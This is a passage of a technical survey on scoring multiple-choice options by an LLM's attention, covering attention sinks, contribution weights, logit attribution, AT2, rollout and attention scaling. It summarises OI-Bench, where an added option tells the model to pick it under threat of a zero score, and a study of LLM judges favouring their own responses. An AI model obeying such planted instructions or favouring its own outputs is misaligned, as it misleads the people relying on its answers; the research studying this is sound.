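Many studies of attention heads compare the option a head scores highest with the correct answer rather than with the model's answer. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (2025), for example, reports that heads chosen by their query-key score are often more accurate on logical inferences than the model's final probabilities, so the answers these heads score highest must sometimes differ from the model's.

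The accuracies of a head and the model set only loose limits on how often their answers agree. If the head is right on a share $a$ of the questions and the model on a share $b$, they can agree on at most $1 - |a - b|$ of them. On HellaSwag, the best head of Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63.4% of questions and the model on 38.8%, so they agreed on at most 75.4%. They could have agreed on as few as 2.2%, because with several options they can choose different wrong answers.

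### Studies in which attention and behaviour move together

Rosenthal and colleagues found a strong relation between attention and accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. For each head, they measured the *attention margin*, the difference in attention between the two most attended option labels. Four heads, which they call copy heads, had margins among the ten largest with each of four label sets. They selected these heads on V\*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, and then applied them to A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge.

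| Labels | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA | Margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.609 | 87.51% | 0.651 | 80.10% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.596 | 87.64% | 0.648 | 79.58% |
| alpha, beta, gamma, delta | – | – | 0.620 | 76.69% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.526 | 85.73% | 0.543 | 75.45% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.509 | 86.19% | 0.499 | 74.34% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.930 on A-OKVQA and 0.934 on V\*Bench. Each rests on very few points, since every label set contributes one average. With four unrelated points, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.930 would turn up about 7% of the time. (The paper's full results give 86.19% for numbers on A-OKVQA, so the summary table may have exchanged the last two figures. If it did, the correlation there would be about 0.985.)

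These averages don't show whether the model answered with the label that received the most attention on any given question. The margin also doesn't depend on which label is ahead. Label length cannot explain the pattern, because each label was a single token. Rosenthal and colleagues controlled for option order when they measured accuracy, but they don't describe doing so for attention.

Another difficulty is that the procedure measures attention from the position of the generated label. If that means the label token itself, the model has already answered, and a head could attend to the earlier copy of the letter just because the two match.

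In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option, E, to 3,000 four-option questions. Option E was unrelated to the question and contained an instruction to choose it, for instance with the threat of a score of zero for any other answer. At the last token before the answer, they measured the size of what heads in Qwen3 8B took from each option, using a norm rather than raw attention weights. They then subtracted the average for A to D from the value for E. The difference was strongly positive for several heads in the deep layers.

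The model nevertheless chose E in only 8% to 16% of cases, depending on the kind of pressure. The published heatmaps don't show how often E received the most attention on individual questions. If it always did, a score based on those heads would match the model's answer on no more than 16% of questions.

The options in this comparison differed in length and position. Option E was always last and could be two sentences long when the others were single numbers, and Liou and colleagues describe no correction for length. The deep layers also contain the heads with the largest outputs overall, so a raw difference between options would tend to be larger there even if E's share were no higher than in other layers.

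Their comparison before and after further training is more informative, because training leaves the length and position of E unchanged. They trained the model to ignore or reject E with two methods, direct preference optimization and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. E's lead in the deep layers shrank with both methods. On questions held out from training, the share of correct answers that E turned into wrong ones fell from 18.3% to 15.4% with direct preference optimization and to 14.3% with PPO.

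That share includes wrong answers other than E, so extra attention to E may reflect distraction as much as a tendency to choose it. Testing E in other places would help. Moving it into one of the first four places raised the share of overturned answers from 15.6% to 40.6% in Qwen3 8B, although each move also put an original option in the unfamiliar fifth place. When E moves forward, its lead in attention should grow if the lead reflects E's influence on the model's answers, and shrink if it comes from E being last.

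*Beyond the Surface* compares two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, on responses that the two models wrote. For each layer, the study averages attention over the tokens of a response and then over all test items. Both judges attended more to the instruction-tuned model's responses, which were generally better. But each judge attended more to its own responses than the other judge did to those same responses, and the study suggests this contributes to self-preference.

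Both judges gave their own responses extra attention, but only one showed much self-preference in its decisions. The study measures self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own model minus the share that a panel of three stronger models awards to that same model. This difference was 25.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.2 for the instruction-tuned version.

The study limited the effect of length by averaging over tokens and capping response length. It swapped the order of the responses for the judgments but doesn't mention a swap for the attention analysis. The judges also may not have read identical prompts. For judgments, the study put two solved examples before the prompt for models without instruction tuning. If it did the same when recording attention, those examples drew some attention away from both responses in the Llama 3.1 8B runs. That could explain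 why this judge attended less to the other model's responses, but not why it attended more to its own.

### Eighty options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that a model's attention and its answers can favour different parts of a long list. They asked models to pick the right passage for a question from 80 candidates. Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini attended more to the later candidates, but both models chose early candidates most often.

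When Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first candidates had the highest numbers, the models still favoured the start of the list, so the preference for early options was not a preference for low numbers. With 160 options on a medical diagnosis task, Llama 3.1 8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time and Phi-4-mini 69%, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

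If the top-scoring options were spread evenly over the list, they could not often match answers concentrated in one part of it. For Llama 3.1 8B on the diagnosis task, 81%, 13%, 4%, 1% and 1% of answers fell in the five parts of the list. If the top-scoring option fell in each part 20% of the time, the score and the model could agree on at most 20 + 13 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 39% of questions.

However, the favourites may be unevenly spread across positions even if the average attention is not. Lin and colleagues compare distributions over positions, not scores and answers on individual questions, and they don't state which heads, layers or reading position they used. If they averaged over all heads, attention in a few heads could match every choice without visibly changing the average.

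Suppose that 4 of 1,024 heads each give the chosen option 0.3 more attention than the other options, as in the earlier calculation. This adds about 0.0012 to the chosen option's average over all heads. Suppose also that the 80 options otherwise average 0.005 each, and that the model chooses each of the first 16 options 5% of the time. Over many questions, the average for each of those 16 positions then rises by only 0.00006, or about 1% of 0.005. The plot would look flat even though four heads gave the most attention to the model's answer on every question.

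This suggests that a small number of selected heads may follow the model's choice, while an average over many heads mostly reflects position, length and other features of the prompt. This hypothesis would reconcile the studies, and the results of Sun and colleagues fit its first half. In one head of Llama 3, the outputs formed four clusters, one for each option. When a misleading passage changed the model's answer, the output moved from the correct option's cluster to that of the option the passage supported, but it stayed in place when the model kept its answer.

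This is evidence about individual questions. The paired prompts had the same options in the same order, so a constant position bias can't explain the jumps. However, the evidence concerns the head's output rather than its attention weights, and the questions had only four options.

The number of options probably also matters. Suppose a head's match with the chosen option exceeds its match with every other option by 3 before the softmax. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, the chosen option gets $e^3/(e^3 + 3)$, or 87%, of the head's attention when there are four options, but only 20% when there are 80. It still gets more of that head's attention than any other option, but its lead is much smaller and easier to lose when averaged with other heads.

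The models' own preferences also weaken as the list grows. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. With scores adjusted for length, the gap fell from 0.57 with 5 options to −0.10 with 160 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.75 to −0.45 in Phi-4-mini. When the gap is small, there is less of a preference for any attention score to detect.

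One could test the hypothesis by selecting heads on short lists, then counting how often those same heads agree with the model on lists of 5 to 80 options, and how often the average over all heads does. As the lists grow, the selected heads should keep matching the model's choices of early options after the average has stopped doing so. If the selected heads also drift towards later options, the hypothesis is wrong.

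Such a test needs a fair number of questions. Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures had an average margin of error of 4.9 percentage points with 200 questions and 1.9 with 1,000. Margins of error for agreement should be calculated by resampling whole questions, because different versions of the same question are not independent.

### What the score adds to the answer probabilities

The logits already give the model's answer, so even an attention score that always agrees with that answer is of limited use. To be more useful, the score has to help predict something else, such as the model's choice when the options are reordered or its answer after reasoning.

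There is some evidence that attention contains extra information of this kind. Liu and colleagues trained detectors to predict whether a model's free-form answer was correct, using four kinds of internal signal: the vectors in the residual stream, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the contributions of each layer, and attention between the question, any supporting passage and the answer. When they trained detectors on combinations of these signals, probabilities and attention were the only pair that did better together than either did alone, and this held for both models tested.

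The vectors in the residual stream were by far the best single signal. Adding the others raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.795 to 0.814, on Natural Questions, which Liu and colleagues kept out of training, when the model answered without a supporting passage. The detector also learned how to combine the attention of every head, whereas an option attention score is a single fixed number per option. It predicted whether the answer was correct, not which option the model would choose.

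For preferences, a direct test is to predict the model's choice in one order from what it did in the other. Let $y_i = 1$ if the model chooses a given option of question $i$ after the swap. Let $D_i$ and $d_i$ be that option's lead in logits and in attention score before the swap, with the option always chosen to be the one that came first. The experimenter fits

$$P(y_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2 d_i)}}$$

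on some of the questions, then fits it again without the term $\beta_2 d_i$, and compares the two versions on the remaining questions. The constant $\beta_0$ absorbs any fixed advantage of the first line or its label. If the version with the attention score predicts no better, the score adds nothing to the logits for this purpose. In the example with 200 prompts, a score that gives the first line the same lead every time would fail this test, because $d_i$ would be the same for every question.

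Running the swapped prompt takes one more forward pass and shows the model's choice directly, without using attention weights. This is usually a simpler way to find out what the model chooses than predicting the swapped answer from the attention score. A score that helps to predict that answer is therefore most useful as evidence about how the model chooses.

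## Why attention and influence come apart, and scores that correct for it

An option attention score can match the model's answer on every prompt even if the attention it sums had no effect on the answer. To estimate the effect, an experimenter also has to know what each head copies from the options and where that information goes.

### The four-head example with outputs

In the four-head example, the average attention mass was higher for option B (0.145) than for option A (0.10). The table adds invented figures for how far each head would move the logit difference ("A" minus "B") if it gave all its attention to one option's tokens.

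| Head | Mass on A | Mass on B | Push per unit from A's tokens | Push per unit from B's tokens | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.04 | 0.28 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.048 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | +4 | −4 | +0.72 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.58 | | | +0.672 |

Together the heads push the answer towards "A", the option with less attention. B gets more attention because of layer 1, which copies nothing relevant to the choice, and head 1 of layer 2, whose output hardly affects the labels.

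### Attention sinks and the softmax

The softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is useful to that head. Trained models usually send the surplus to an *attention sink*, a position that receives much attention and contributes little content. This is most often the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token in Llama 3.1 8B received 70.8% of the attention on average but supplied only 14.2% of what the attention layers wrote. (The paper prints identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.)

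An attention sink can change which option scores higher even though it is part of neither option. Suppose the first token is the sink, and two heads split their remaining attention between options A and B, one 3 to 1 in favour of A and the other 3 to 1 in favour of B. If the sink takes 90% of the attention in the first head and 60% in the second, the averages are 0.0875 for A and 0.1625 for B. Swapping the two sink percentages swaps the averages, so A scores higher, even though neither head has changed its relative attention to the options. Converting each head's weights on the options to shares before averaging removes this effect but, as described earlier, has the drawback of counting all heads equally.

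The softmax also turns equal changes in the query-key score into unequal changes in attention weight. Adding 1 to a position's scaled score multiplies its odds by about 2.7, which raises a weight of 0.50 to 0.73 but a weight of 0.01 only to 0.027. Heads that already attend strongly to an option therefore dominate any average of differences in weight.

Some models, including Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, have several sinks. If the line break after option A is a sink, A will score highly regardless of its content. Swapping the options' contents would reveal this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its internal vector and the first token's is above 0.95 (1 means the vectors point the same way, −1 means they point in opposite directions). An experimenter can run the same check on every option token before computing a score.

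Sinks still have some effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vectors tend to point slightly against those of other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank those vectors towards zero, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. They argue that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens.

They approximate the length of a head's output as

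$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{s^2\|v_1\|^2 + 2s(1-s)\gamma + (1-s)^2\kappa^2},$$

where $s$ is the sink's share of the attention, $\|v_1\|$ the length of its value vector after the output matrix, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ the dot product of the two. With lengths of 0.3 and 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the output is shortest when the sink takes about 88% of the attention. The other 12% can fall on the options and count towards their scores while the head writes very little.

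### What a head copies from an option

A large attention weight has little effect when the token's value vector is short, and the two often occur together. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a correlation of −0.29 between the log of a token's attention weight and the log of its value vector's relative length.

They also tested how well a token's attention weight predicts its contribution to the output of an attention layer. For tokens other than the first, the weight alone explained 45% of the variation. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying it instead by the vector's alignment with the layer's output raised it to 83%. With the first token included, the weight alone explained only 5.5%.

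Direction also matters because, as the first section showed, a head can make the option it attends to less likely. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) cites earlier work on "copy suppression" heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a token they attend to. If the last head in the four-head example had its pushes reversed in this way, it would move the logit difference by 0.72 towards "B".

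Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) also found opposing heads in a small classifier that detects malicious prompts. Some heads pushed towards "injection" and others towards "benign". One head in the last layer was among the strongest in both directions, depending on the prompt. A score therefore has to measure each head's direction on each prompt instead of giving the head a fixed plus or minus sign.

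### Information that reaches the answer indirectly

Even a head's exact output shows only which position the information came from, and that position may already contain information from other words. For example, the line break after the last option can hold the result of comparing the options.

To check for this, the experimenter can change the content of option A without changing its length, then compare the value vectors at option B's tokens before and after. Any difference must have come from option A.

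Information can also travel through tokens that belong to neither option, such as "Answer", so attention from the colon to the options may be close to zero throughout. Feed-forward layers can also change the information at a position before a later attention head uses it.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced such a route in Llama 3.2 1B. They told the model to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student", changing only the word that described the student. They then patched internal values from a run with one word into a run with another.

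Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer at that word alone had nearly the same effect on the answer as replacing it at every position. But the early feed-forward layers had no noticeable direct effect on the logits. They influenced the answer through attention layers in the middle of the model, where some heads attended much less to the describing word after the replacement. Attention weights at those heads would have shown that the word mattered, but not that an earlier layer had determined how much attention it received.

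The study shows that a small change at one token can affect a multiple-choice answer mainly through later layers. It varied a description of the model's role, not the options, so it cannot show how often preferences affect answers this way.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first debated these problems in much smaller models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers that combined a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount, attention did not correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input or internal value changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace also found that they could often change the attention weights a great deal without substantially changing the prediction.

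Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and observed the effect on the classifier's decision. Zeroing larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients predicted the effects better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model produces all its weights with the same learned parameters. They therefore trained complete models to give similar predictions with different attention.

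They also supplied the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The network classified texts better with the original weights than with the alternatives, which suggests that the original weights contained useful information about the words. But on some tasks, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so attention could not explain much on those tasks.

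The disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention could offer one useful explanation even if others existed. Meeting that standard doesn't show that attention to an option caused the model to choose it, since a different set of attention weights might give the same answer while favouring the other option.

Jain and Wallace's point about alternative weights also applies to current models. Each value vector in Llama 3.1 8B contains 128 numbers, so keeping a head's output and the sum of its weights exactly the same imposes 129 conditions. When the head can see more than 129 tokens, it has more weights than conditions, so there is always a way to change the weights that meets them all. However, these changes may move very little attention between the options, and they may not exist for the 30-token example prompt.

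Other results from 2019 apply less directly to current language models. A recurrent network that reads in both directions can mix information from the whole text into every position, so it may matter little which position the attention layer selects. In a causal language model, the positions of the first option cannot hold information about the second option, which comes later. Current models also have hundreds or thousands of heads with different functions, so testing particular heads is more useful than judging attention in general.

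### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2) that learns a weight for each head. For a piece of text $s$, its score is

$$\text{AT2}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, m^{(l,h)}(s),$$

where $m^{(l,h)}(s)$ is the head's attention mass on $s$, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is the learned weight. Plain averaging is the special case in which every $\theta_{l,h}$ is the same.

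To learn the weights, they took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each example, blocked attention to a random half of the source tokens and recorded how probable the original reply still was. They then adjusted the weights so that the summed scores of the remaining text tracked these probabilities as closely as possible. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new reply then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

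In tests on summaries, questions about documents and the model's own written reasoning, AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removing text better than plain averaging did. Averaging did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model. In one example, the model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the three relevant distances, but the averaged score was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

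Cohen-Wang and colleagues credit earlier work for the more general finding that averaged attention is accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. An experimenter therefore can't assume that averaging will work on a new model just because it worked on a previous one.

AT2 must be changed before it can be applied to option scores, because it gives each head one weight for all sources. In the four-head example, the last head's attention to A's tokens raises the logit for "A", while its attention to B's tokens lowers that logit. With a single weight, the head would count as positive evidence for both options or as negative evidence for both.

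Removing text also increases the attention on the tokens that remain. In that head, blocking A's tokens raises the weight on B's tokens from 0.12 to 0.12/0.70, or 0.17. The head's effect on the logit difference then falls from 0.72 to −0.69, a change of 1.41. A's tokens contributed only 1.20 of that, and the other 0.21 comes from the extra attention on B. A score trained on such removals therefore estimates the effect of removing an option from the prompt, which differs from how much the option contributed while both were present.

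### A password hidden in a long prompt

Researchers can also test a score on a task where the relevant text is known. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. They checked that it answered correctly, then measured how much of each method's total score fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question, which were the only relevant parts of the prompt.

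With prompts of 10,000 tokens, six existing methods put between 94% and 99% of the score on the irrelevant text. They included two methods based on gradients and one that alters attention, but not plain averaging. The best result was from AT2 on Mistral 7B, which put 5.6% of the score on the relevant text, compared with 0.72% if the score were spread evenly over all tokens. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which searches for small additions to the attention that make the password more likely, reached 15.4%.

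These percentages understate how well the methods distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens are relevant, so even a very small score on each of the others adds up to a large total. AT2's 5.6% on Mistral means that a relevant token scored about eight times as much as an irrelevant one, on average. At 1,000 tokens, where AT2 put 20.4% of the score on the relevant text, the ratio was only 3.3. This ratio rose with prompt length for all six methods in both models that Zhang and colleagues tested at 10,000 tokens. The percentages therefore fell because the prompts contained more irrelevant text, not because the methods became worse at distinguishing it from relevant text.

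Comparing two options is less sensitive to this problem because it leaves out most of the prompt. But the irrelevant tokens that AT2 scored highly were often punctuation and common words such as "the", which options also contain. An option with more of them could score higher for that reason alone.

### Weighting attention by what it carries

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Applied to an option, the score becomes

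$$S_{\text{norm}}(o) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j \in P_o} a^{(l,h)}_{n,j}\,\big\|x_j W_V W_O\big\|.$$

The correction requires one forward pass and the value vectors, which most software already stores. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the first token's average share from 70.8% to 15.9%.

Suppose that in the four-head example, the lengths equal the sizes of the pushes, which are 0 in layer 1, and 0.2 and 4 in layer 2. Summed over the heads, A scores 0.30 × 4 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 1.208 and B scores 0.536, so the corrected score favours the right option. But if the heads in layer 1 copied vectors of length 20 that had nothing to do with the labels, A would score 2.408 and B 4.136, so the score would favour B even though the effect on the logits would still favour "A". The score would stay the same if the last head reversed its pushes, because lengths are never negative.

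Contribution weights add direction. For one head with output $o_n$ at the final prompt token, the contribution of position $j$ is

$$c_{n,j} = \frac{o_n \cdot \left(a_{n,j}\, x_j W_V W_O\right)}{\|o_n\|^2}.$$

These values sum to 1 over all positions, and a negative value means the position opposes the head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace $o_n$ with the whole layer's attention output to compare heads within a layer. The extra computation consists of vector products and needs no further forward pass.

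They tested the measure on four models by removing the value vectors of tokens that scored high or low. Removing high-scoring tokens should damage the model's predictions, and removing low-scoring ones should not. On both tests, contribution weights did better than attention weighted by vector length, and raw attention did worst.

The main comparison excluded sinks from removal. When sinks were included, removing the tokens with the highest raw attention made the models collapse immediately. The test would normally count such damage as evidence that attention identifies influential tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone reasonably treat it as a separate effect, because a model can depend on a sink that has no relevant content. The exclusion makes sense for option scores, since a sink outside the options cannot explain why the model chose one of them.

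Contribution weights have a more serious limitation for preferences because they measure alignment with the output of a head or layer, not with the choice between "A" and "B". For example, an output might have two components, one for the subject of the question and one for the logit difference. If option A's token contributes (5, 0) and option B's contributes (1, −1.5), the total is (6, −1.5). The contribution weights are then 78% for A and 22% for B, even though only B's token affects the logit difference.

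### Measuring the push on the labels

The *direct logit contribution* measures alignment with the choice itself. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the columns of the final matrix that produce the logits for the two labels. An option's total direct contribution is

$$C(o) = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{j \in P_o} a^{(l,h)}_{n,j}\, x_j W_V W_O\,(u_A - u_B),$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which the model rescales the vector at the final position before computing the logits. If that rescaling also has fixed weights, $u_A$ and $u_B$ should include them.

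A positive $C(o)$ means that the option's tokens push the model towards the label "A", whichever option they belong to, so the two contributions have to be added, not subtracted. With $\rho$ set to 1, the four-head example gives $C(A) = 1.208$ and $C(B) = -0.536$, which sum to 0.672. When the labels are swapped, the experimenter must reverse the sign before averaging, so that a positive number always means a push towards the same content.

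The calculation takes one forward pass. For each head, $W_O(u_A - u_B)$ needs to be computed only once, and in Llama 3.1 8B it is a vector of 128 numbers. The head's push from any token is the dot product of this vector with the token's value vector, multiplied by the attention weight. Some heads in this model share value vectors, but their pushes can still differ because their output matrices differ.

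Gema and colleagues used this measure to find heads that retrieve facts from a text when the answer doesn't repeat the text's wording. They scored each head by its push towards the correct answer from the relevant passage, minus its push from an equal length of other text. To test the ranking, they replaced the top heads' queries with average queries, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on the specific query.

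On Qwen3 8B, doing this to the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. The overlap fell to 0.148 when the heads were chosen by a ranking that used the same subtraction but only attention weights, and to 0.292 when they were chosen by an older ranking based on whether the most attended token matches the generated one.

Gema and colleagues found that disabling heads that pushed towards the correct answer mainly from irrelevant text had little effect. This counts against the objection that disabling any head that pushes strongly towards the correct answer would make the answer worse, whether or not the head retrieved anything.

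Ranking heads by logit contribution did not always work better than ranking them by attention alone. The two rankings did about equally well on two of the six models, and on Gemma 3 27B the attention ranking did better once more heads were disabled. With 20 heads disabled, it reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contributions. Both scores are therefore worth computing, particularly since they come from the same forward pass.

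A head's direct contribution also misses what later layers do with its output, as with Chinchilla's content gatherer in layer 24. Gema and colleagues compared their ten best heads with the ten best found by activation patching, which captures these indirect effects. Only two heads were on both lists for Qwen3 8B, and three for Gemma 3 12B. Patching every head took roughly a hundred times more compute.

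### Following indirect routes

*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to account for information that moves through several tokens. It averages the heads of each layer into one table $\bar A_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ for the information that stays in place, and multiplies the layers:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A_l + I\right) R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

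Suppose that in layer 1, the word "Answer" gives 0.8 of its attention to "poem", while the colon gives "poem" none. In layer 2, the colon gives 0.5 to "Answer" and 0.02 to "poem". The colon's direct attention to "poem" averages 0.01 over the two layers. If "poem" attends only to itself in layer 1, rollout gives ½ × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.11, 0.10 of which comes through "Answer".

Rollout handles sinks badly, though. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If every layer sent 70.8% of attention to the first token, all other tokens together would have about a millionth of the rollout score after 32 layers. The options could still be ranked, but the ranking would depend on tiny numbers. Rollout also ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers, and its scores are never negative.

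Multiplying attention by its gradient includes later layers and can preserve the sign. For a logit difference $D$, the score of position $j$ in one head is

$$a_{n,j}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_{n,j}}.$$

This estimates how much $D$ would fall if the weight dropped to zero and the other weights stayed the same. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all heads together. In the four-head example it gives the exact contributions, because no later layer changes them. In a real model it is an approximation that can fail when the weight's effect isn't close to linear.

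*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this score from the final prompt token to compare how much names and descriptions affected answers to multiple-choice questions about celebrities. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, names scored higher in the middle and later layers.

When a prompt contained several names or several descriptions, they used the highest score among them, which favors whichever type appears four times in the options. But names also scored higher when the prompt contained one name and four descriptions, so this advantage cannot explain the whole result.

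Their formula uses the gradient of the model's prediction error and takes the absolute value of the sum over heads. It can identify words that affect the answer, but because of the absolute value, an option the model is pushed away from can score as highly as one it is pushed towards. To measure a preference, it is better to use the gradient of the logit difference and leave out the absolute value.

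*AttnLRP* goes further and traces a logit difference back through attention and feed-forward layers to the input tokens. It uses special rules to pass contributions through each part of the model, and it also takes one backward pass. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to mistakes on standard tests to explain why a model produced a wrong token instead of a particular correct one. They found it informative for some failures but "not universally applicable".

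Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the labels already form the pair. But the researchers also excluded pairs whose logits differed by less than 1, partly because changes in numerical precision could shift the difference by up to about 0.5. On preference questions where the model is nearly indifferent, the difference would often fall below that limit.

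The methods differ mainly in whether they can detect a push against an option and whether they include later layers:

| Score | Cost per prompt | Detects a push against an option's label | Includes later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by vector length | One forward pass | No | No |
| Contribution weights | One forward pass | No, only opposition to a head's or layer's output | No |
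| Direct logit contribution | One forward pass | Yes | No |
| Attention rollout | One forward pass with full attention tables | No | Attention only |
| Attention times gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, without the absolute value | Yes, approximately |
| AttnLRP | One forward and one backward pass | Yes | Yes, approximately |
| AT2 | Less than one further pass, after about 64,000 for training | Not separately for each option | Only through the learned weights |

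### How much of the answer the options account for

For most option scores, the direct logit contribution is the best correction to start with. It takes little more computation than recording attention, and it can be checked against the model's output. The contributions from all heads and positions, all feed-forward layers and the final prompt token's initial vector should add up to the logit difference, apart from rounding and any constant terms in the model. A large discrepancy points to an error in the calculation, such as a missing rescaling factor.

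The same sum shows how much of the answer came directly from the option tokens. If the full logit difference in the four-head example is 1.8, the option tokens supply 0.672 of it, or 37%, and the rest comes from other tokens and the feed-forward layers. The percentage can mislead when large positive and negative contributions cancel, so the experimenter should also report the separate amounts.

If the options contribute very little, the choice may have reached the final position indirectly, or the answer may reflect a bias towards a label. Repeating the calculation with the options' contents swapped between labels helps distinguish the two. A contribution that favours the letter "A" in both orders is a label bias, even if it comes from the token "Answer" or the colon. If the contribution instead switches letters to follow the poem, it carries information about the content, and the next step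 is to find out how that information reached that token.

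## Testing the score by changing the attention

Even the direct logit contribution comes from an unaltered run of the model. To show that attention to an option causes the choice, an experimenter has to change the attention and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers change the attention in three main ways. *Blocking* or *scaling* lowers the attention weights on an option. *Pattern patching* gives a head the weights it had on another prompt, but the head still copies from the current prompt. *Output patching* replaces the head's entire output.

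### Blocking an option and scaling its weights

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, used blocking to study how models list three cities in a country without repeating one. They zeroed the attention weights from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, in every head of every layer, and measured how the outputs of the feed-forward layers changed. They also found that late attention layers attend to answers the model has already given and lower their logits. Blocking attention to an option can therefore make that option more or less likely. If blocking attention to option A makes "A" more likely, that attention was lowering its probability.

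Scaling is a milder form of blocking. The experimenter multiplies the weights on an option by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and then has to decide whether to rescale the whole row so that it sums to 1 again. If $m$ is the head's attention mass on the option, rescaling gives

$$a'_{n,j} = \frac{\lambda\, a_{n,j}}{1-(1-\lambda)m} \ \text{ for the option's tokens}, \qquad a'_{n,j} = \frac{a_{n,j}}{1-(1-\lambda)m} \ \text{ for all others.}$$

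Adding $\log \lambda$ to the option's scaled query-key scores before the softmax has the same effect.

In the last head of the four-head example, blocking A with rescaling changes the effect on the logit difference from 0.72 to −0.69. Without rescaling, B's weight stays the same and the effect falls only to −0.48.

Leaving the row unscaled isolates the contribution of one option, but the head's attention weights then sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal use. Rescaling keeps the sum at 1 but mixes the effect of losing A with the effect of extra attention to B, the sink and everything else. A third method moves weight from one option to the other and keeps their total fixed. Moving 0.20 from A to B in this head changes its effect from 0.72 to −0.88. This third method fits the causal claim best, since an option attention score compares the options with each other.

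Blocking every head at the final prompt token from attending to the answer options still lets information about them reach that token indirectly, through tokens such as "Answer". Blocking attention can also disrupt more than intended, as it probably did when Ok and Lee stopped option tokens from attending to the passage.

### Scaling attention to two people

In October 2024, Adiga and colleagues published ATLAS, an early method that changes a model's choice by scaling attention. One of their prompts mentions a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. Nothing in the prompt settles the question. ATLAS works as follows:

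1. Run the prompt once and note which person the model is more likely to name.
2. In each layer, average over all heads the attention weight from the final prompt token to the first token of that person's description.
3. In the layer with the highest average, multiply the weights on the whole description by factors from 1 down to 0.01, and keep the factor that brings the two people's probabilities closest to equal.
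4. Do the same in the next two layers.

The formula leaves all other weights unchanged, so the edited rows sum to less than 1.

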